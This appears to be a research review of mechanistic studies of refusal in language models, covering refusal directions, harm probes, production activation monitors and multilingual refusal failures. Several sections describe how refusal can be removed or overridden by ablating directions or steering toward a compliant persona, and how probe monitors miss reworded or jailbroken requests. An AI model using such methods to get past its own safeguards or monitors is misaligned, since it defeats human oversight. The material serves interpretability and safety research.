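Models refuse for many reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Two concerned things a model can't do, two were for requests too vague or incomplete to answer, and one was over-refusal. For each kind, the researchers computed a direction from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

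In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions grouped together, separately from the directions for missing abilities and unclear requests.

Two refusal directions can have a cosine of 0.5 without sharing any refusal signal, because most of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the average activations for hate speech, incomplete requests and harmless prompts are all equally far from one another. They then form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from the harmless average to the other two meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5.

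Steering gives better evidence that the directions have something in common. Joad and colleagues built a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that a model without steering refused exactly half of each. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma made it refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Llama and Qwen behaved much the same way. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen refusing 50% of the harmful prompts and 47% of the harmless ones, about the same as without steering.

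When a model refuses nearly everything, the directions can't differ much in their effect on refusal rates. The researchers also tried weaker pushes, and refusals of harmful and harmless prompts still rose together, though more gradually for the directions unrelated to safety.

What did differ was the wording of the refusals:

| Prompts behind the direction | What the steered refusals emphasized |
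|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | That it is not human |
| Incomplete requests | Brief confusion |
| Unanswerable or unsupported requests | That the task is impossible |
| Hate speech, crime and professional advice | Moral judgment or professional disclaimers |
| General safety prompts and over-refusals | Safety, illegality or harm |

A refusal direction therefore seems to represent some of the usual reasons for refusing as well as the decision to refuse. This could also explain the yoga reply, since the direction came from harmful prompts and could have introduced talk of danger into the reply.

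To find out why different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Gemma and Llama. They found a small core of features that were active across many kinds of refusal, and many others that were active in only one or a few. Adding the average of ten refusal features had much the same effect as adding a full direction, while adding randomly chosen features had much less effect. The core features do not have a single clear meaning. The language model that labeled the features described several shared ones as about harmful or prohibited content, but it gave some features a harm label on one test set and a label about missing abilities on another.

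### Refusing a question with no known answer

Refusals for lack of knowledge help separate declining from harm because the reason for declining has nothing to do with danger. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 groups of four prompts, with each group sharing a topic and format. One prompt might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and another for the number of a real person whose privacy is at stake. The other two are close variants that a model should answer.

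The researchers subtracted each answerable variant from its refused counterpart, so the two directions did not share a baseline, unlike most directions in the 11-kind comparison. They used three chat models and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. This much overlap would be hard to explain if the refusal direction stood only for harm.

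A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that earlier layers determine whether the model will refuse, and later layers determine whether the reason is lack of knowledge or safety.

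*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports much lower cosines. The study used 64 pairs of prompts for each of three reasons to decline: ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm. In Qwen3 4B, the cosines between the three most effective directions were only 0.09 to 0.19. Steering along the direction for one reason could still affect whether the model declined for another. When asked who played a character who doesn't exist, the model first replied that it was unsure, but after the researchers subtracted the harm direction, it named an invented actress.

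The two sets of cosines probably differ partly because the researchers chose their prompts and layers differently. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six models refused or answered as intended, and they reported the layer with the highest cosine. Itai and colleagues sorted prompts by content, regardless of how the model responded. If a model answers many of the ambiguous questions, the resulting direction will contain less of any refusal signal. Both studies support a shared component, but its size is uncertain.

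### How many directions refusal needs

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes to control refusal reliably. They define the steering dimensionality of a behavior as the smallest number of directions, *t*, that meets two criteria:

- **Monotonicity:** up to *t*, each additional direction makes control stronger, or at least no weaker.
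- **Saturation:** beyond *t*, further directions add little or nothing.

Both criteria apply to adding the directions to cause the behavior and to removing them to prevent it. The measure of control is the share of replies that change as intended and remain coherent. If one, two, three and five directions succeed on 30%, 60%, 90% and 91% of prompts, respectively, the steering dimensionality is 3. If one direction succeeds on 95% and using more does no better, it is 1.

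The researchers tested Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on two kinds of refusal. In safety refusals, a model refuses harmful requests because of its training. In the other kind, it refuses because it was instructed to refuse everything, including a harmless question about nuclear fusion. For each kind, the researchers extracted directions from 200 contrasting pairs, using three methods. They then tested one, two, three and five directions on 50 queries per setting, with three replies to each query.

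Removing one direction was enough to prevent safety refusals in both models, but removing five was not enough to prevent refusals that the models had been told to give. In Llama, removing the directions did not prevent those refusals in any setting. In Qwen, it changed them but also made many replies incoherent.

The contrast between the two kinds of refusal is less clear-cut than it looks from the numbers. Wang and colleagues looked for the safety-refusal directions using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, but for the ordered-refusal directions they used pairs of refusing and agreeing replies to the same harmless question. Part of the difference could therefore come from the choice of pairs. Three extraction methods failed with five directions, but some other set of five might still work. The order to refuse also stays in the prompt, where it remains available to later layers and tokens.

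One of their tests avoids the problem of different contrasts. Removing the safety direction did little to stop a model from refusing when instructed to. If the direction stood for declining in general, removing it should have disrupted those refusals too. The model evidently has another way to produce a refusal, perhaps the same one it uses to follow any other instruction.

More than one direction can control refusal, even when the dimensionality is 1. In Wang and colleagues' tests, different extraction methods gave different directions that controlled safety refusals comparably well. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a search for directions that control refusal but barely affect one another when removed. The search found several, although each new one tended to be less effective than the last.

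These results fit best with the refusal direction standing for a trained tendency to decline, mixed with some of the usual reasons for declining. Harm alone does not explain the overlap with refusals due to missing knowledge, nor does declining in general explain why refusals the model was ordered to give survive. The direction may still act first by producing the stock opening of a refusal, at least in small models.

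### What feeds the gate and what can override it

The single direction that controls refusal combines information from many parts of a model. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) measured how much individual attention and MLP steps add to this direction. In Qwen3 4B and a Mistral model, one early attention component contributed more than many later ones, although it sat seven to ten layers upstream. Arditi and colleagues had earlier examined the eight attention heads (the separate units within an attention step) that contributed most in Qwen 1.8B. On harmful prompts, these heads drew mainly on the tokens of the request.

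Once the refusal signal is present, it acts through a limited part of the network. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced the effects of an added refusal direction through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. About 10% of the connections between components from the steered layer onward were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect.

They also separated how attention chooses which tokens to read from and what information it copies from them. When they held the choice of tokens fixed at what it would have been without steering, performance fell by an average of only 8.83%. When they did the same with the copied information, it fell by 64%. The refusal direction therefore works mostly by changing the information attention copies, and hardly at all by changing which tokens it reads from.

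Different refusal directions can act through largely the same connections in a model, which helps explain how they can have similar effects. Cheng and colleagues obtained refusal directions in three ways in Gemma and Llama. The cosines between the directions were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections they acted through overlapped by about 90% or more. The affected attention heads made words of refusal more likely, such as "never" and "forbidding", but also words for harm, such as "malignant", so refusal and harm are hard to separate even downstream of the direction.

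A model's persona can also override refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting instructions to be compliant with instructions to be the opposite. They added it to two models and tested them on 313 harmful prompts. Refusal fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5 7B. However, 56% of Llama's replies were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so only 42% counted as bypassing refusal.

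The persona direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction (cosine −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen), but a strong push along it would still have moved the activations somewhat away from refusal. Adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer did not restore refusals, but adding it at later layers partly did, raising Llama's refusal rate to as much as 65.5%. Zhong and Li infer that the persona acts after the model has computed the refusal signal, as the model turns that signal into words.

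Their main evidence is weaker than it looks. When they removed the persona direction at layer 20, Llama's refusal rate returned to 96.8%, while removing a random direction made no difference. But they had also added the persona at layer 20, so removing it there largely undid their own intervention. Removing it at layer 18 had almost no effect, as expected, because that layer comes before the one where they added it. The experiment shows that a late intervention towards compliance can override refusal, but not how much a persona that the model adopts in ordinary use affects the gate.

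Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that refusal in one such model depended jointly on its activations and its written reasoning.

### What "detachable" can mean

Researchers can control refusal through very few dimensions while leaving most of a model's other abilities intact. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 70B, its score on a broad test of knowledge went from 79.9% to 79.8%, and its score on school mathematics went from 91.2% to 90.8%. Most of their other models showed similarly small changes, though Qwen 7B and Yi 34B were partial exceptions. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 2.3 points in Llama 3 70B. TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics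 that models often refuse to discuss.

None of this shows that the gate works independently of the rest of the model. Suppose a refusal signal *r* is the sum of registered harm, *h*, and all other influences, *c*, and the model refuses whenever *r* is above 1. If *h* = 2, the model refuses when *c* = 0 but answers when *c* = −2. Setting *r* to 0 makes it answer in both cases. The result would be the same if *c* had no effect on the gate, or if computing *h* required everything the model knows.

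The ability tests have the same limitation. They show that the rest of the model mostly works without the refusal direction, but not whether the refusal direction depends on the rest of the model. To test that, researchers would need to damage or withhold some of the model's knowledge and check whether it still refuses the right requests.

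## Whether the probes read harm or the wording of requests

Most evidence for harm recognition comes from comparing a model's activations on harmful requests with its activations on harmless ones. If the two sets of requests also differ in wording, a probe trained on them could detect the wording instead of the harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and concluded that probes mostly learn typical phrasing and trigger words.

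### High accuracy that vanishes on new datasets

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on each model's activation at the last token of the prompt, in the last layer. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, its accuracy was above 98%. They then trained it on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions for chat assistants, and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested it on three datasets it had not seen. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, and Dolly contains only harmless ones. Four of the 14 results were:

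| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 85.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 7.5% | 11.9% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 84.0% |

An accuracy of 0.5% on HarmBench means the classifier labeled 99.5% of those harmful requests as harmless. The Qwen2.5 14B classifier in the last row did best on both HarmBench and AdvBench, but it still missed more than half of the requests in each.

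Guessing would give about 50%, so the classifiers must have relied on something HarmBench shares with Alpaca. Grammatical form is a plausible candidate, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while HarmBench and Alpaca consist mostly of instructions. It is probably not the only one, because Dolly also contains many questions, yet the classifiers labeled at least 79% of its prompts as harmless.

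Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases and has no access to the language model. Its accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Because a classifier can tell these datasets apart without understanding harm, a probe's near-perfect score on them is very weak evidence that it reads harm. The probes may still have used different cues from the classifier.

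### "How to make a bread"

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the original requests still labeled 63 to 92% of the rewritten requests as harmful.

GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned requests without changing their harmless content. For requests based on AdvBench, the share that the classifier labeled harmless rose from 24.4% to 82.7% in Gemma 3 4B, from 20.6% to 96.0% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 26.4% to 99.8% in Qwen2.5 14B. Since only the phrasing changed, it must have caused most of the false alarms.

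The rephrasing test included no rephrased harmful requests, so a classifier that labeled everything in the new style as harmless would have scored 100%. The cleaned requests may also have been odd, because the instructions to GPT-4o asked for replacements that look or sound like the original words, and gave the example of turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A reader can still guess the original request, and perhaps a language model can too.

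To test whether the classifiers were responding to trigger words, the researchers used the safe prompts from XSTest, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The classifiers flagged 40 to 80% of them.

Changing the probe did not help much. Classifiers trained on BeaverTailsEval scored between 23% and 46% on AdvBench, whether they used the first, middle or last layer. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on cleaned requests as the original classifier. Probes on base models transferred about as badly as probes on chat models.

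### How style gets into a probe

A toy example shows that a probe can fail in all these ways even when the model represents harm perfectly. Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for style and one for harm. Style is 4 for a request that reads like the harmful training set and 0 for one that reads like Alpaca. Harm is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The training averages are (4, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones, so the difference of means is (4, 1). The cut-off halfway between the two groups' average scores is 8.5.

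| Request | Activation | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in the harmful set's style | (4, 1) | 17 | Harmful |
| Harmless, in Alpaca's style | (0, 0) | 0 | Harmless |
| Harmful, in Alpaca's style | (0, 1) | 1 | Harmless (wrong) |
| Harmless, in the harmful set's style | (4, 0) | 16 | Harmful (wrong) |

The probe classifies every familiar request correctly but misclassifies every new combination, although the second number alone would classify all four correctly. The failures that Wang and colleagues found therefore come from the probes and their training data, and don't show whether the models represent harm.

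The toy model also fits one of their plots, in which harmful requests and their cleaned versions fell in the same cluster. The researchers took this as a sign that the models' internal states mainly reflect structure. But the plot showed only the directions of greatest variation, and a smaller harm signal could lie along another.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the probes. When they asked three of the chat models whether a prompt was safe, the models were right on 96.5 to 100% of prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. This shows that the models can tell harmful from harmless requests when asked, but it is weaker evidence that they do so when simply given a request, because the question itself may lead them to work out the answer. The researchers also did not report asking about the cleaned requests, where a request's style no longer indicates whether it is harmful.

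Better data can greatly improve a probe's performance. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used sparse autoencoders to find accidental differences between the classes in their dataset. After removing these differences, they found that linear probes performed almost perfectly, even on data unlike the probes' training set.

The confound still weakens earlier studies that compared datasets from different sources, as Zhou and colleagues did. Zheng and colleagues' study is less vulnerable to it because they matched their harmful and harmless questions.

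Zhao and colleagues' clusters give mixed evidence on whether the model's representations track harm or wording. Harmful requests that a model answered may lie close to the ones it refused simply because they are phrased similarly. But alarming words alone don't explain the clusters well, because harmless requests that models refuse tend to contain such words, yet they grouped with the other harmless requests at the last instruction token.

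The results of the reply inversion task are harder to explain by style. In the toy model, adding the direction (4, 1) to a request about a cake changes both its style and its harm. A change of style would not obviously make a model answer that a cake could cause harm, so the harm component is the more likely cause. The direction could still consist mostly of style, as it does in the toy model.

### How much the first layer already holds

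If harm readings depend mostly on individual words, they should be available very early in the network. After the first layer, attention has had only one chance to combine information from different tokens.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5 7B to tell apart ten categories of harm, such as violence, harassment and invasion of privacy. They used only harmful prompts, so differences in style between harmful and harmless datasets could not help. The probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt, and the researchers averaged its AUC over the ten categories:

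| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| After the first of 28 layers | 0.903 |
| At the layer that did best on validation data | 0.937 |
| With shuffled labels | 0.497 |

The first layer provided about 92% of the later layer's advantage over chance, so most of the information that distinguishes these categories seems to come from the words themselves.

Identifying the type of harm a request involves is a different task from identifying whether the request is harmful. A word such as "gun" strongly suggests the weapons category, but it doesn't show whether the user wants to shoot someone or store a rifle safely. The category results show how much of a request's topic can be identified from its wording, but whether the request is harmful could depend on more than its topic.

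Llorente-Saguer found AUCs above 0.92 for harm itself from the early layers onward in three of four model families. Wang and colleagues reached 94 to 98% accuracy on familiar data using only the first layer. Neither result is surprising, because word counts do about as well on similar data. To find out whether later layers add anything, researchers need harmful and harmless requests that word counts can't separate.

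### Alarming words in harmless requests

XSTest was meant to test this, but the results conflict. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five models using AdvBench and Alpaca. The probes flagged no more than 1.2% of the 250 safe XSTest prompts as harmful, far below the 40 to 80% that Wang and colleagues reported. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), an AdvBench-trained probe gave the safe prompts an average score of 0.21, with 12% above the 0.5 cut-off. XSTest's unsafe prompts averaged 0.49.

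A low rate of false alarms on XSTest does not show that a probe detects harm. Schwarz also trained two text classifiers on the same data, one counting words and the other counting short strings of characters. They flagged only 4.8% and 0.8% of the safe XSTest prompts, though neither used a language model. AdvBench consists mostly of instructions and XSTest mostly of questions, so a classifier trained on AdvBench may label XSTest prompts safe because they are questions. It could also miss unsafe ones for the same reason.

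*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a stricter comparison in Falcon-Mamba 7B, a model that carries information forward in a running internal state instead of using attention. The comparison used harmful and harmless XSTest prompts matched on their surface features. A harm probe separated the two classes, but a probe that used only surface features had an AUC of 0.54, close to guessing. This is better evidence of a harm signal beyond surface wording than the false-alarm rates are, because surface features alone could barely separate these prompts.

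### Matched twins

Schwarz tested his probes on 450 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, or "twins". The requests in a pair share a topic and have a similar structure but ask for different actions. For example, both might concern the same kind of malware, with one user wanting to deploy it and the other wanting to analyze it during an authorized investigation. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed and labeled every pair. His main results come from a set of 70 pairs:

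| Detector | AUC after training on AdvBench and Alpaca, tested on AdvBench and XSTest | AUC of the same detector on twins | AUC after training on twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word and character counts | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 | 0.954–0.955 |

The last column for activation probes covers three of the five models and more flexible classifiers. Schwarz tested these classifiers on pairs he had kept out of their training.

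The activation probes lost much of their accuracy on the twins, but the text classifiers fell almost to chance. Both were trained on the same requests, but the probes evidently detected something about harm that the word counts missed. AUCs also fell by 0.165 to 0.344 on the other 380 pairs.

After training on twins, the text classifiers did nearly as well as the probes, so the twins must still differ in their words. This is hard to avoid, because if one user wants to deploy malware and another wants to analyze it, their requests have to be worded differently. A researcher can match topic, length and grammar, but if the wording were identical, the model would have no way to tell the requests apart.

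The probes' cut-offs also transferred poorly to the twins. Schwarz set each cut-off to catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench requests and then applied it unchanged to the twins. The probes caught 94 to 100% of the harmful twins but also flagged 69 to 99% of the harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless twins.

This happened even though the probes scored the harmful request above its harmless twin in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. Suppose a harmful malware request scores 9 and its twin scores 8, while a harmful fraud request scores 5 and its twin scores 4. Both pairs are in the right order, but any cut-off that catches the fraud request also flags the harmless malware request. The score in this example reflects how dangerous the topic sounds as well as what the user wants to do. Choosing new cut-offs on other twins reduced the problem, but the error rate, averaged across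 the two classes, was still 23 to 33%.

Other classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca data made the opposite mistake of missing harmful requests. They caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful twins, though they flagged at most 21% of the harmless ones.

A broader training set worked much better. Schwarz collected 4,082 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories and fitted a difference of means to them, correcting for the directions along which activations vary most. Without any training on twins, the probes had AUCs of 0.945 to 0.974 in the three models he tested and ordered all 70 pairs correctly. This is evidence against the view that activations represent little more than style and trigger words. Much of the failure on twins seems to come from training on AdvBench and Alpaca.

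Even these improved probes were unreliable at a fixed cut-off. They and a related method caught 87 to 97% of the harmful requests among the 70 pairs and flagged 13 to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets of twins, they caught 56 to 91% of the harmful requests and flagged 5 to 14% of the harmless ones.

### Activations against text alone

A probe could read more than individual words and still provide little that a separate text classifier couldn't. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared the two on 15 chat models. The test set contained 2,248 requests reworded to look like the opposite class. The harmful ones used slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tactics, and the harmless ones contained violent words or jailbreak-style wrapping.

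The researchers read activations at the last instruction token. They trained every detector except Llama Guard 3, which they used as released, on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests. They also measured how many harmful requests each detector caught when its false-alarm rate matched the model's own rate of refusing harmless requests. The model itself refused 32.1% of the harmful requests.

| Detector | What it reads | AUC | Harmful requests caught |
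|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Activations | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Word-count classifier | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.811 | 39.5% |

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a separate, much smaller language model computes to summarize a sentence's meaning. The linear probe beat the word-count classifier in 14 of the 15 models, but it did only about as well as the embedding classifier. The probes seem to pick up both words and meaning, though not much more than a small text model can.

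The probe's one clear advantage was on harmful requests that came with a persuasive justification. Its AUC on these was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, and it was ahead in all 15 models. This required the full 2,000 examples per class. With 500 per class, the best activation-based detector scored 0.77 on the whole test set, while the embedding classifier scored 0.80.

The probe was also better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones with violent vocabulary. When the researchers set its cut-off using only harmless requests of this kind, it caught far more harmful requests than the model refused. At that cut-off, however, its false alarms largely shifted from violent vocabulary to jailbreak-style wrapping. It flagged 59% of harmless requests with such wrapping, while the models refused only 4% of them.

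Mishra and colleagues also checked whether a harm score follows the text of a request or the model's own decision to refuse. For two models, A and B, they took only the requests that one refused and the other answered. Let π<sub>A</sub> be the chance that A's score is higher on a request that A refused than on one that it answered, and let π<sub>B</sub> be the same for B. Their measure is

Π = π<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>B</sub> − 1

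If the scores depended only on a request's text, both models would give each request the same score. Since B answered everything that A refused in this set, a π<sub>A</sub> of 0.7, for example, would mean a π<sub>B</sub> of 0.3, and Π would be 0. A positive Π means that each model's score follows its own refusals. Latent Guard's typical Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the post-instruction token, compared with 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal word.

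This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two tokens carry different signals and extends it to many more models. It doesn't show that the signal at the last instruction token is more than a reading of the text, since any text classifier would have a Π of exactly 0.

In one harmless request from the test set, the user asked for synonyms for "happy" that they could "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, but Latent Guard flagged it at the last instruction token, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the post-instruction token. Latent Guard was wrong to flag the request in both models, but in Gemma its mistake matched the model's own over-refusal.

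At the post-instruction token, Latent Guard caught 44% of the harmful requests, more than the models refused. But on the full test set, every activation-based detector that clearly beat the models' refusals also tracked the models' decisions about whether to refuse. Mishra and colleagues conclude that such a detector mostly predicts the model's behavior early and can't check it independently. Part of the detectors' advantage also comes from how the researchers counted refusals, by searching replies for stock phrases. In a sample of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

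Each probe in this comparison reads a single token, and most read a single layer. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead combined safety-related neurons from many layers into one detector, which generalized better to unfamiliar test sets than existing guard models. The comparison could therefore understate a harm signal that is spread across layers or tokens.

### Neurons chosen without labels

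Another way to keep a harm detector from learning a dataset's style is to not use a labeled dataset. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether individual neurons in a model's MLP layers can detect harm.

Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that made them fire most, automated descriptions of those passages, and what the neurons contributed to the model's output. Nobody trained the neurons to separate a harmful dataset from a harmless one, so they could not have picked up stylistic differences between the two.

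The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Their advantage over keywords suggests that models form features related to harm that do more than match dangerous words. But these features could still be responding to dangerous topics, in which case they would also fire on a harmless malware analysis. The trained classifiers may do better because they combine many features, or partly because they pick up on patterns in the labeled data.

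Shone and Dunlap also found that adding these neurons' vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, so later layers respond to the neurons' output.

### Probes in deployed systems

AI companies use activation probes despite these problems, mainly because they add almost no computation to answering a request. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems in which a probe screens requests and a language model then checks some of them.

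Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, focusing on requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid in this area because harmless defensive security work can look very similar to an attack. The training data included examples of such work along with attacks, multi-turn conversations and ordinary requests. All the test sets differed from the training and validation data, so the results measure how well the probes handle new kinds of input.

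Long prompts were a particular problem. Many probes score every token and take the average, which can hide a short harmful passage in a long document. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 9,980 score −1, the average is about −0.99, and a cut-off of 0 would miss the attack. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe called MultiMax that takes the highest-scoring token instead:

score = Σ<sub>h</sub> max<sub>j</sub> (*v*<sub>h</sub> · *y*<sub>j</sub>)

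Here *y*<sub>j</sub> is the processed activation for token *j*, and each *v*<sub>h</sub> is a learned direction. The probe finds the highest value along each direction and adds these values. In the example, a MultiMax probe with a single direction would score the document 5 and flag it. This design generalized better to long prompts, even though the researchers had trained it only on shorter ones. They found that good performance across all their tests also required varied training data.

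Their best probes performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to classify the prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This suggests that probes need not be much worse than asking a model. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also reports that probes can substantially outperform asking the model directly, given enough training data.

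Kramár and colleagues combined the two methods by accepting the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sending uncertain cases to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash checking 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic has another reason to want monitors that read activations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, which makes their written reasoning less useful for detecting misbehavior.

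Jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult for the Gemini probes. The new designs also did little to stop attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through. Varied training data can prepare a probe for many styles of request, but these attackers can keep looking for one the data did not cover.

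## How the harm signal reaches refusal, and where it is lost

A model can recognize harm and still comply, so the harm signal must sometimes get lost between recognition and reply. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for this loss in Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major languages of India. Multilingual models often refuse a request in English but answer it in another language, which gives researchers naturally occurring failures to study.

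### One harm direction in six languages

Sarvam-30B has 19 layers and writes out its reasoning before it replies. In every layer except the first, a mixture of experts replaces the usual MLP. Each of these layers has 128 small networks, called experts, and sends each token through six of them. An additional shared expert processes every token.

Kompella and Mahajan used 100 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. For each language, they computed a harm direction as a difference of means. At layer 11, the cosine similarity was about 0.90 between the English direction and the Indian-language directions, and about 0.95 among the Indian-language directions.

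These middle layers also carry less information about the prompt's language. A probe for language was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. The model seems to convert requests into a form largely shared across languages, detect harm there, and then return to a language-specific form.

Because the prompts are translations, any accidental difference in content between the harmful and harmless sets would carry over into all six languages and raise the cosine similarities. The signal's strength also varied more across languages than its direction did. The averages for harmful and harmless prompts were 37.4 units apart in English but 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and probes for harm were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

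### A late change in another direction

Kompella and Mahajan compared Sarvam's activations on refused and answered requests at the point where the model gives its verdict. The difference between the two, the refusal contrast, was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. It was concentrated late in the network, with a length of 2.2 at layer 4, 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18.

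Refused and answered requests differed somewhat along the harm direction, with the largest gap, 0.95 standard deviations, at layer 9. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a refused request would score higher than an answered one about 75% of the time. The harm score therefore helps predict refusal, but the large change that accompanies a refusal happens later and along another direction.

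### One push fades and repeated pushes work

If the later layers simply copied the harm signal into the reply, strengthening it once should make refusal more likely at the output. Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 and estimated, layer by layer, how likely a refusal word would be if the model stopped computing there:

| Layer | Change in log-probability of a refusal word | Probability multiplied by |
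|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 | 5.5 |
| 12 | +1.62 | 5.1 |
| 14 | +0.62 | 1.9 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 | 0.27 |

Steering had a clear effect where the researchers applied it, but it lowered the refusal word's probability at the output, which was already below one in a quadrillion. Sarvam normally reasons before it answers, so a refusal word may not have fit as the next token anyway.

By contrast, when they added the direction again at every token the model generated, Sarvam refused 65% of the harmful Indian-language requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. The samples were small, with 95% intervals of 50 to 78% and 1 to 13%. Adding a random direction at the same strength made the model refuse only about 13% of the harmful requests.

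Repetition can matter because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Suppose each push gives the model a 2% chance of turning towards refusal, and the push occurs at 50 points in its reasoning. The chance that it turns at least once is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, although a single push would almost never have a visible effect.

As in Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments, strengthening the harm signal makes the model refuse, even though the push contains little of the change that accompanies a refusal. Harm recognition is therefore a cause of refusal and distinct from it. The low refusal rate on harmless requests also suggests that the effect of the push depends on how much harm the model had already registered. For example, suppose the model refuses requests with a harm score above 4. A push of 2 would make it refuse a harmful request that it had answered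 at a score of 3, but it would still answer a harmless request that started at 0.

The push also worked less often after layer 8. In a sweep over layers, it restored refusal in 87% of cases at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. These rates are rough, since the 80% at layer 10 is well above the 65% in the main test at the same strength. Kompella and Mahajan infer that the model commits to refusing or complying around layers 11 and 12.

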